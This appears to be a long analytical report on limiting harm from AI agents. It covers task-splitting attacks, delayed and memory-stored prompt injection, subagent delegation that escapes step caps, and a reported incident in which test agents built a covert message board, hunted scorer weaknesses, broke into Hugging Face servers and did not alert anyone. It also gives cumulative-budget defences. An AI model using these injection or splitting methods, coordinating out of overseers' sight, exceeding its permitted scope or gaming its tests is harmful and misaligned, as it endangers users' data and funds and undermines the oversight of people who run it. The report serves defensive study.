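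That is still a substantial gain for a weak model that could not answer the questions, and the same model did the splitting and assembly. So, at least for these questions, dividing a problem takes less knowledge than solving it. The training on harmless exam questions supports this. It improved the attack, and further tests traced the improvement to better splitting rather than greater general ability.

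Jones and colleagues accept the objection in part. Their argument applies only to attackers who cannot produce the harmful result alone, since other attackers gain nothing from combining models. Their tests on flawed code show how the gain varies with the attacker's own ability. The uplift below is each weak model's success rate with Claude 3 Opus minus its success rate without it, in percentage points.

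| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The two smallest Llama models gained little because they couldn't make much use of good help. Mixtral also gained little, but it could already do a quarter of the tasks. Llama 2 70B gained most because it couldn't do the hard part itself but could finish the job with help. Five models aren't enough to establish a rule, and Mistral 7B fits this pattern only loosely. Still, the objection seems to hold for attackers with the most capable of these models but not for those with mid-range ones.

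The uplift also depends on what else the attacker could use. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and a serious attacker would use a better one. Brown and colleagues found similar uplift with other leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. As these models improve, a frontier model's help will add less to tasks they can already do alone, but the two together will be able to do harder tasks.

DecompBench is less informative on this point. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused nothing but completed none of the tasks, so removing refusals alone was not enough. They didn't test it on the pieces, and they used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to split the tasks. The experiment therefore can't show that an attacker with only a weak model could have produced the pieces. This may matter little in practice, since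 open-weight models have overtaken GPT-4o.

Weak models are also an imperfect substitute for people without expertise, though Brown and colleagues suggest them as a cheap one. Such a person may know less biology than a small model but be much better at noticing a wrong answer. Choosing correctly among four options is also much easier than building a working weapon, so these figures are better evidence that splitting gets past refusals than of how much damage it enables.

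Evidence from real attackers is mixed on how much skill matters. Talos concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them, and that novices produced tools with limited functions and struggled to improve them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation.

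The two findings may be compatible. Talos judged the quality of what hackers built, while Guru and colleagues scored the hackers' intentions, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Both samples leave out attackers who weren't caught. Guru and colleagues found that the espionage group used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out for the software that linked the techniques together, dividing the work and passing results along.

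That group is also the best example of how people who can split a task may still benefit from help. Its members knew how to break into a network, and Claude saved them labour. In Anthropic's example of one stage, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next move. A small team could therefore attack about thirty organisations, several of them at once.

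An agent can also give the user access they lack. The clerk who wants to pay a false invoice knows exactly how the fraud works, but still needs the assistant if only the assistant has permission to make payments.

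## When injected content continues a task later

An outsider can use the office assistant's permissions without sending it a request. Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant saves some of that text. Days later the clerk asks for something else, and the assistant acts on the saved text. An injection is *delayed* if it takes effect in a later run than the one in which the assistant read it, and *stored* if it also outlasts the session. The clerk starts both runs without intending harm, and the outsider spends no time on requests.

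Injected content can continue a task later even when each run is limited to one action. For example, one run saves a note and a later run makes a payment. The runs are linked by state carried between them, such as the conversation history, the agent's long-term memory, or a file. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who study attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, distinguish poisoning one conversation from permanently poisoning memory, and note that the first can lead to the second.

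### Conversation history

An email that the assistant has summarised stays in the history for later requests in the session. The first run leaves only a transcript and a normal-looking summary, so anyone who checks it will find that the assistant read an email. When the clerk replies, a new run begins and the step counter restarts. A session counter would cover both runs, but two short runs are unlikely to reach its limit.

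Delay can also get around safeguards that apply only while the agent is reading suspicious content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the discoverer's own account of one such case, explains that Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data. But if the action waits for the user's next message, the new run seems to be responding to the user. The OECD incident record *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger used this kind of delay to plant false data in Gemini's long-term memory.

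Google then blocked the known form of the attack, but a security company found another. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes text in an incoming message that caused Gemini to act only after the user's next ordinary reply. In demonstrations, Gemini operated smart-home devices, saved a false fact about the user and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages, so one reply would have been enough to start a new run every day. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had fixed it. SafeBreach does not report that anyone used the method against the public.

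### Long-term memory

Many assistants keep notes about the user and load or search them in later sessions. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves the instruction as a default rule. The saved rule looks like any other preference, and the agent still completes the expense summaries.

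A session counter also starts from zero in a new session. In some products, a separate program reads the conversation and then writes the memories, so writing them adds nothing to the agent's step count.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT persistent memory in May 2024, and *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that websites, documents and images could make ChatGPT save instructions that sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. According to Techzine, Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after Rehberger's demonstrations. SafeBreach's later attack still changed Gemini's memory.

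Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of such an attack in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper listed in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant, and cannot see the assistant's memory or any later conversation. The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories about the user, 700 pairs in all.

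When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second. The researchers then mixed false memories with genuine ones and started new sessions without the document. When the new request was on a related topic, the software retrieved an action-changing false memory 94% to 98% of the time, and agents acted on the retrieved memories in 60% to 89% of tests. On unrelated topics, retrieval fell to 13% to 18%.

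With all stages combined and a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve, 3% to 66% of the attacks on agents' actions succeeded when the later request was related, and at most 5% when it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to act on a retrieved memory, but it still did so 60% of the time. Its resistance therefore came mostly from declining to store the text in the first run.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

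In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents over longer series of tasks. They added the attacker's text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent do ordinary tasks, each with a fresh context. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems. The table shows how often, in percent, the attacker's goal was met after an automated search adapted the text to each memory system.

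| Memory system | In the session that read the text | In each later task | At least once later in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 4.3 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 25.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 24.7 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

With every memory system, the adapted text was more likely to work in a given later task than in the session in which the agent first read it. Text that had not been adapted was less likely to work later, so an attacker has to adapt the text to gain this advantage. If the attacker does, a first run in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the agent has ignored the text.

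A long history of genuine use weakened the attack. After about 50 harmless sessions, the attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, though, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series.

The later run doesn't need a user to start it. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both user-started and scheduled sessions. An attack that made the agent secretly copy email to an outsider succeeded in 80% of user-started sessions and 60% of scheduled ones. Another that copied chat messages succeeded in 87% and 100%, respectively. There were only 15 trials per setting, so these differences mean little. Whenever one of these attacks succeeded, the agent also completed its assigned task.

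Refusing the instruction may not remove it. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that models sometimes refused a malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could act on it. In Bouke's model, the first run might count as a safe stop even though the hazard of later runs has increased. A cap calculated from the risk of a single run does not account for that increase.

### Files and other artifacts

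A file can continue a task without containing any instruction. Suppose someone emails the office assistant a false notice that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant updates the supplier list. The first run leaves a new account number in a spreadsheet, where it looks like any other. Weeks later, a different agent may read it when another employee asks for a payment. That agent's counter records a file read and a payment, but not who supplied the number.

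*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker can pass through files when no monitor tracks their origin. The attacker makes every request, so this is a decomposition attack, not an outsider's injection. A small uncensored model splits a forbidden task into pieces, and the agent works on them in separate contexts. The researchers wipe the conversation between contexts but keep the files, which contain no instructions, only material that looks like ordinary data. A final request combines the results.

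The monitor in this setup receives the current request and tool call but not the history of the files. An attack succeeds only if no step is refused and the final files contain the forbidden result. The table compares this method's success rate (%) on each model with that of the most successful of five other methods.

| Agent's model | Context-fractured decomposition | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
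| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 37.1 | 52.8 |

Lin and colleagues report that the method beat one multi-turn jailbreak by 28 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest lead they report. It beat the best alternative on that model by 18 points, but on Mistral Small 3.2 it did worse than the best alternative by 16 points.

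The tasks are also milder than the word "exfiltration" suggests. Many of the 53 are ordinary questions, such as what rating a hotel in Paris has. They count as violations because the agent's standing instructions prohibited it from giving exact values from its files.

This experiment is one of the few on splitting with a known cap. Lin and colleagues limited runs to 20 to 30 turns, depending on the setup, and applied the same limits to every method. They did not vary the cap, so the results can't show whether a lower one would have mattered.

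Adding a judge that could veto tool calls lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 79%. Given all the requests from successful attacks together, a monitor flagged 60% of the multi-turn jailbreaks, but only 26% of the split attacks when harmless requests were mixed in.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares places where planted text can survive. The researchers ended the first session, discarded the conversation and kept the memory, files and application data. Across 486 cases and five models, the text influenced a later session as intended 42% of the time. The text arrived as a request in these tests, so the rate could be quite different for text that an outsider buries in an email.

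Stored text reached the model every time if the software always loaded the store into a new session, and about half the time if the agent had to search for it. Planting a false fact worked in 74% of cases, changing an action in 36% and changing a preference in 7%. A false account number is one such fact, and an agent may have no reason to question it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta has proposed a rule that limits what an agent can do within a session, whatever the number of steps. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

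- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule requires supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive data or systems, and can change things or send information out, all within one session. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window. The rule works well within one session. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' email and has access to the firm's accounts cannot leak account data if it cannot send or change anything.

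Suppose the office assistant works in two sessions. In the first, it reads email from outsiders and saves supplier details but has no access to the bank or to private data, so this session has properties A and C. In the second, it gets no email, but it reads the saved details and pays the invoices, which seems to require only B and C. Each session appears to follow the rule, but a false account number can still get from the email to the bank.

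The second session in fact has all three properties, because the saved details came from an outsider. Parts of Meta's guidance support this stricter reading. One of its example agents filters everything in its context by author, and Meta tells developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C. But a developer who checks only that the context window is fresh would miss the problem.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves a related result, with computer-checked proofs. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan but never obeys injected text. The real agent counts as secure if the reference agent has every leak that the real agent has. An agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection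 makes a single call, that the timing of the model's obedience is fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees only the content and order of the agent's messages.

The monitor may return the tools in a new session only if starting that session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, not just the visible conversation. Dongol notes that this condition isn't met if the agent can retrieve memories from earlier sessions.

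In Dongol's model, a program may safely keep the content of an old email and use it as a value, as long as the new session doesn't show it to the model as text. The action-selector pattern relies on a similar separation. This separation stops the model from obeying the email, but it doesn't make the value correct. Dongol's standard also covers only data leaks, so a payment to the wrong account could still meet it.

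### Recording where stored text came from

One defense is to label everything the agent stores by its origin. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents currently retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from. Lin and colleagues suggest recording the session, the request and the agent's role each time an agent writes a file, and showing this record to the monitor when another agent reads the file. They have not tested the idea or established how much storage it would need or how often it would block legitimate work.

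Markers that only the model reads protect some models much better than others. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside content and told the assistants not to form memories from it. For false memories about preferences and beliefs, this lowered the storage rate from 99.8% to 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 95% to 4.8% for Kimi K2.6. But GPT-5.4 still stored 70% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 79%. Another defence, which used optimised instructions, held Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 65% once the attacker adapted.

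Ordinary software would be safer for enforcing the labels. The payment tool could refuse any account number that a manager hadn't entered, however the model interpreted it. But labels are hard to keep accurate as agents rewrite their notes. Yang and colleagues found that planted text spread into new or previously harmless entries in all five memory systems. With A-MEM and adapted text, 13% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material got it only from such entries. The software would have to apply the original label to every summary and copy of the text. In an office that relies on email, most of the memory might soon be labeled as coming from outsiders.

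### Clearing memory or restricting its use

Another defence is to wipe the agent's conversation, memory and files after every run. This would close off all three routes, but it would also remove the handover files that long, legitimate tasks need. Wiping only the conversation is less disruptive but much less effective, because the attacks still worked when Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did this in their experiments.

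A firm could try to delete only the planted text, but it would have to find it first. Xie and colleagues tested four filters, which detected 0% to 15% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 0.4% to 36% when it reappeared in a later session. A scanner built by Pulipaka and colleagues did much better, scoring above 0.96 at locating planted text in documents, but it has to catch the text before it is stored. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) points out that some memory systems leave no trace that a user can inspect. Asking the agent to clean up is also risky. *Bad Memory* found that agents sometimes removed the planted text but sometimes moved risky instructions to a more trusted place.

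The third reply is to make restrictions follow the data. If the assistant is barred from making payments after reading an outsider's email, it is also barred after reading a note based on that email, even in a new session. This matches Dongol's condition that the tools stay disabled while the untrusted text can still reach the model. It would severely limit the assistant in the clerk's office, which reads outside email every day and could no longer pay invoices on its own once its notes contained any of that email.

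A person could lift the restriction for one payment at a time. Two of Dongol's examples show that the scope of that approval matters. In the first, the user approves the next message, whatever it contains, so an injected message can use up the approval and send out private data. In the second, the user approves an exact text, and no other message can go out. For the office assistant, the clerk would need to approve the account number and the amount. The assistant could then take 11 steps or 1,000 and still make only the payment the clerk had approved.

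This protection depends on the clerk's check. If the assistant had already updated the supplier list from the false email, even a careful clerk could compare the false account number with that list and approve it. The clerk needs a source that the assistant can't change, such as a signed contract.

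## When the model carries a task across runs

An agent can also continue a task across runs without a user or an outsider dividing it up, by starting further runs or leaving something behind for them. It may delegate to other agents or, with the user's permission, schedule its own later runs. In several cases in 2026, agents carried work from run to run without permission.

### Subagents with their own counters

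When an agent delegates to a subagent, the agent's instruction counts as a new request because it comes from outside the subagent's loop. If the harness gives each subagent a new step counter, the cap on the first agent no longer limits the work that the original request can cause.

Suppose the office assistant has a cap of 11 steps and starts one subagent in each of its first ten steps, and every subagent has its own cap of 11. One request from the clerk can then lead to 121 steps. If the subagents may delegate in the same way, the maximum is 1,221. With the assistant's earlier hazards, 11 independent runs have about a 10% chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. Limiting how many requests the clerk may send wouldn't help, because the clerk sent only one.

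Delegation also means that the user doesn't have to know how to split the task. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues gave a coordinating model ordinary-sounding office requests that would break company policy if agents carried them out in full. One request was for a continuous feed of customer account data to a cloud service, so that board members could see live figures on their own devices. The model planned three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. Each subtask is routine, but together they would put customers' personal data on an outside service without the agreement the policy requires.

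The researchers had a model write the requests to avoid tailoring the wording to weaknesses they knew about. They tested 14 scenarios from finance, security and human resources. The coordinating model, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that anyone can download, produced three subtasks for each scenario, and two filter models checked every request and subtask. A scenario counted as a successful attack only if neither filter flagged anything, a direct version of the request was clearly harmful, and two other models classified the whole plan as a policy violation.

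All 42 subtasks passed both filters, and ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) counted as successful attacks. With a weaker coordinating model, Llama 3.1 8B, only five (36%) did. But the weaker model produced a plan in only nine scenarios, which accounts for much of the difference.

Ahad and colleagues argue that a better filter for single subtasks could not solve the problem, because the violation exists only in the plan as a whole. But in their results, a language model that examined the steps of each plan for violations found one within a single step in all 14 plans, so a more capable check on each subtask might have caught some of these attacks. Adding filters did not help much. One extra filter flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, but also 7 of 24 harmless ones.

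The proposed defense is to check the whole plan before any subagent starts. Together, a model that judged the plan and a set of fixed rules about where data may go flagged all ten successful attacks and none of eight harmless plans. Catching all ten is weak evidence that the check works, because an attack counted as successful only if that same model had flagged it. The fixed rules weren't used to define success, and they caught nine of the ten on their own.

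The study used only fourteen scenarios, with prompted models standing in for working agents, so it doesn't show how often real systems would complete such plans. It also didn't test step caps, but because each subtask is short, a low cap on each subagent would probably have stopped few subtasks.

### Later runs that the user allows

A user may let an agent arrange its own later runs. The clerk might write, "Chase this supplier every Monday until they send the missing invoice." The assistant sets up a weekly run, and each run starts with a full allowance of 11 steps. At a risk of 1% per run, the chance of at least one out-of-scope effect is about 4% over four weeks and 40% over a year, so the total risk depends on how many runs the permission covers.

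A broader permission can keep the cap from limiting the total number of steps. If the assistant may schedule a follow-up whenever it runs out of steps, it can continue for as long as it keeps rescheduling, and the cap only pauses the work between runs.

The assistant's notes for its next run also work as instructions, although the clerk may never have read them. Other agents that can read the same storage can use the notes too. The largest known case of agents working together without permission began with notes like these.

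### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI.

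The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone.

The conditions were unusual in three ways. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Many tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all write to the same internal store of software packages, called Artifactory.

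About 1,200 agents used this store as a message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The attacking agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

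Most of the agents were looking for information about how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed. From these figures, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks, not runs, so it doesn't mean that an agent with an impossible task was 47 times as likely to join at any given step.

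### How the message board came back

An earlier board appeared in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. According to OpenAI, agents often began writing to shared systems as a memory aid or to test how a system worked, and agents that found the notes inferred that others were present.

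On 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. Staff investigated, found that agents had gained administrator rights, and rebuilt the service by 6 July. OpenAI says the rebuild also cleared the message board, but only as a side effect. One internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the people leading the July response did not realise what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

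By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store. That night another agent started the main board, apparently unaware that one already existed. Agents therefore came up with the idea at least twice within a day, without the old messages to guide them.

OpenAI traces this to training. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board existed, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The company thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the model later. If so, the rebuild removed the messages but not what the model had learned from earlier runs. A developer who clears all files and memory between runs has the same problem if the model has since been trained on those runs.

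Material that agents left in the store also remained after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and later removed Artifactory from the test environment. It also shut down the research model, so nobody could observe whether its agents would have built another board. Those agents had already passed some files through outside services.

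### Whether limits on each run mattered

Neither account mentions a step cap. OpenAI says it gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer. Wijk and colleagues report that the budgets varied and that many agents ran for several days, but OpenAI removed the exact budget sizes from the published version. The accounts therefore don't show how many steps any run was allowed.

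The size of the budget did seem to affect whether an agent joined the board. As Bouke reads a chart in OpenAI's report covering seven levels of reasoning effort, participation was about zero at the three lowest levels and rose to about 7% at the highest. The agent that started the main board had been able to write to the store for seven hours before it posted its first message. If runs had been much shorter, they might have ended before any agent created a board.

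Joining an existing board took less time. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Agents that arrived during the attack on Hugging Face joined it very quickly. A cap might therefore prevent agents from inventing a channel but still leave them enough steps to use one. This is an inference, because nobody varied the cap while keeping everything else the same.

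Once the board existed, an agent could hand its work to a successor with a larger budget. The board's founder did this about ten hours after the first message by sending a file of notes to a new agent with the same task. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this successor.

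The board also preserved information that an agent had lost. Crashes sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and had no memory of sending them.

The limit on each run even helped the group in one respect, because it produced a steady supply of agents for the riskiest work. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them, so coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, which had less to lose. Several agents also left scripts running that sent information about the scorer to the board after the agents' own runs had ended.

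Stopping many agents at once had a larger effect. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process rather than exhausted budgets. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The remaining agents still downloaded private source code from Hugging Face about a day later, before the company locked them out.

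### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke examined 22 published incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside its permitted scope. Seven, including the one at OpenAI, involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended for that purpose. The channels included OpenAI's package store, a disused public wiki, messages on a code-hosting site and public file-hosting services.

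The pattern may partly reflect how people recognise such incidents. If several agents misbehave without communicating, a report may well describe them as separate cases. A second person, who classified the incidents independently, agreed with Bouke about coordination 86% of the time, so a few cases were open to interpretation.

In all seven cases, the agents could reach outside an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The task was impossible in three cases, and it is unclear from the reports whether it was impossible in three others. In the seventh, there was a way to complete the task, but the agents weren't allowed to use it. An impossible task may therefore make this behaviour more likely without being necessary for it.

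Two of the seven incidents occurred in evaluations, three in training, two in other internal tests and none in deployment. Only one of the 22 incidents, the production database deletion of July 2025, involved a deployed agent, and that agent worked alone. This is only weak evidence that deployed agents are safer, because AI companies can search complete records of their own tests, while a firm that uses an agent may keep poorer records and has little reason to publish an embarrassing incident.

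### From test agents to deployed agents

Deployed agents usually have safeguards that the ExploitGym agents lacked. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, running the model with the standard instructions and harness of OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Those products also use a second model to review risky actions, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

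These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they are a good reason not to apply the incident's rates to deployed agents. The risk still matters, since even a low rate per run adds up over many runs.

Smaller budgets probably help too. OpenAI's products don't offer the largest budgets from the test, and participation was close to zero at the lowest effort levels. But the agents in the test first had to discover a hidden board, whereas many deployed agents have shared storage from the start. Carlini's compiler agents, for example, coordinated by design through files in a common code repository.

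The behaviour also appeared in a model that OpenAI offers to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran the rest. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also had reduced safeguards, so their part in the attack shows what the public model could do without its usual protections, but not how often customers should expect this behaviour.

A firm also can't assume that one agent will report another. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. The search may have missed some, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and found that it made mistakes. But many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and very few held back for that reason.

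In the clerk's office, five copies of the assistant might share a mailbox and a supplier list, which they could use to pass on a way around payment approval. Some of their tasks will also be impossible, such as paying an invoice while the approval system is down.

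## Limits that count across requests

If five copies of the assistant share a mailbox, a limit on each copy does not limit their total. A *cumulative budget* limits the total of something across requests. Whoever sets one has to decide what to count, for whom and over what period. A firm could count steps, money or irreversible effects. It could keep a separate count for each session, account or principal, or a single count for all its agents. The count could run for an hour or a month, or until some event resets it.

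### Contactless cards

Payment cards already have limits of this kind. Banks in the EU normally have to apply *strong customer authentication*, a check of at least two separate things, such as possession of a card and knowledge of its PIN. Article 11 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip this check for a contactless payment of up to €50, as long as the payments since the last check either total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

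The €50 limit on each payment resembles a cap on steps per request, because a thief with a stolen card could get around it by making many small payments. The cumulative limit stops the thief after a few payments.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a bank may count either the money spent or the number of payments. The thief can spend at most €150 if the bank counts money, but €250, in five purchases of €50, if it counts payments. Counting money can also suit the card's owner better, because it allows twenty €5 coffees in a row without a PIN.

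The count applies to each means of payment, not to each person. According to the EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*, a plastic card and its digital copy on a phone have separate counters even if both draw on the same account, so a thief who takes both could spend €300. But the person who put the question to the EBA pointed out that if the two shared a counter, and entering a PIN on either one reset it, a lost card would stay usable for as long as its owner kept paying by phone.

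The count has no fixed period. It resets at the next in-person purchase or cash withdrawal with strong authentication, as another EBA answer explains. Authenticating an online payment doesn't reset it. Resetting the count in person makes sense for a limit on theft, because someone who has the card and knows the PIN is probably the owner.

The UK had similar limits until 19 March 2026. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that the regulator removed the £100 limit per payment and the PIN check after £300 or five payments. Under the new rule, the FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026), a provider may skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as low-risk. The limits still apply in the EU, where a new payments regulation is pending. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) notes that the Council of the EU adopted its position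 only on 29 October and that Parliament has yet to vote. PwC Legal expects most of the technical standards under the new law 12 to 18 months after it takes effect.

Some agent products also limit use across runs. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a setting that can, for example, limit each user to five runs per hour. With an 11-step cap, that would allow each user 55 steps an hour, or 1,320 a day. GitHub also limits how many further agents a run may assign work to. The default is one, so that three agents can't each start three more. By default, though, the hourly limit exempts anyone with permission to change the code, so it doesn't cover the users whose runs could do the most damage. It also counts all runs equally, so a run that reads one file uses as much of the allowance as one that deletes a database.

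### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes counting the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. The main test simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. The agents are random processes, not language models. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, meaning money it couldn't recover from the orders.

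On an ordinary day the agents stay within that tolerance. In the simulation, a supplier's price alert makes it rational for every agent to buy at once, and for a short period each agent is a hundred times as likely to propose an order at any moment. The fifty agents propose about 125 orders during the alert, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day. The median order is around $15,000, and on average the company can recover three quarters of an order's value.

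With only the limits on each agent in place, every agent complied and all the orders went through. The company still exceeded its tolerance on all 300 simulated days, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. Ten agents would have been safe under the same limits, but exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

Mohammadi then added one ledger for the whole company, which blocked any order that would take the total over the budget. Exposure stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaged 0.48 times the limit, and was about the same for every fleet size. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, because 300 runs are too few to rule that out.

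### Reserving before acting

The ledger runs outside the agents, so no agent can change its own balance. When an agent proposes an order, the ledger looks up a *charge*, its estimate of the loss, and lets the order go ahead only if

reserved + committed + charge ≤ budget

"Committed" is the total charge for completed orders, and "reserved" is the total for orders in progress. If a new order fits within the budget, the ledger reserves its charge before the order leaves the company. The ledger moves the charge to the committed total when the order is complete, or releases it if the agent cancels. It makes the same check against the budgets of the agent, the agent's group and the company in a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

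Without a reservation, two agents could both see that $10,000 was left and both spend it. For contactless limits, the EBA counts executed payments rather than reservations. That is good enough for a card, which can hardly make two payments at once, but a thousand agents can act in the same second.

Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. When losses registered instantly, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With the same delay as the price alert, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as having no shared limit, because the agents had already sent their orders before the losses appeared.

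### Splitting a transfer

The ledger charges each order a deliberately pessimistic amount, the 95th percentile of its possible loss, which the actual loss exceeds only one time in twenty. For the simulated orders, this charge is 52% of the order's value, while the average loss is 25%. When the ledger has charged its whole $250,000 budget, the expected loss is therefore about 25/52 of that amount, which is where the 0.48 comes from.

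Because the charge is proportional to value, an attacker gains nothing by splitting an order. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces small enough to pass the limit on each order. With only those limits, the full amount went through and exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. With the ledger, $459,000 went through, no matter how small the pieces were. At 52 cents on the dollar, that amount used $239,000 of the budget.

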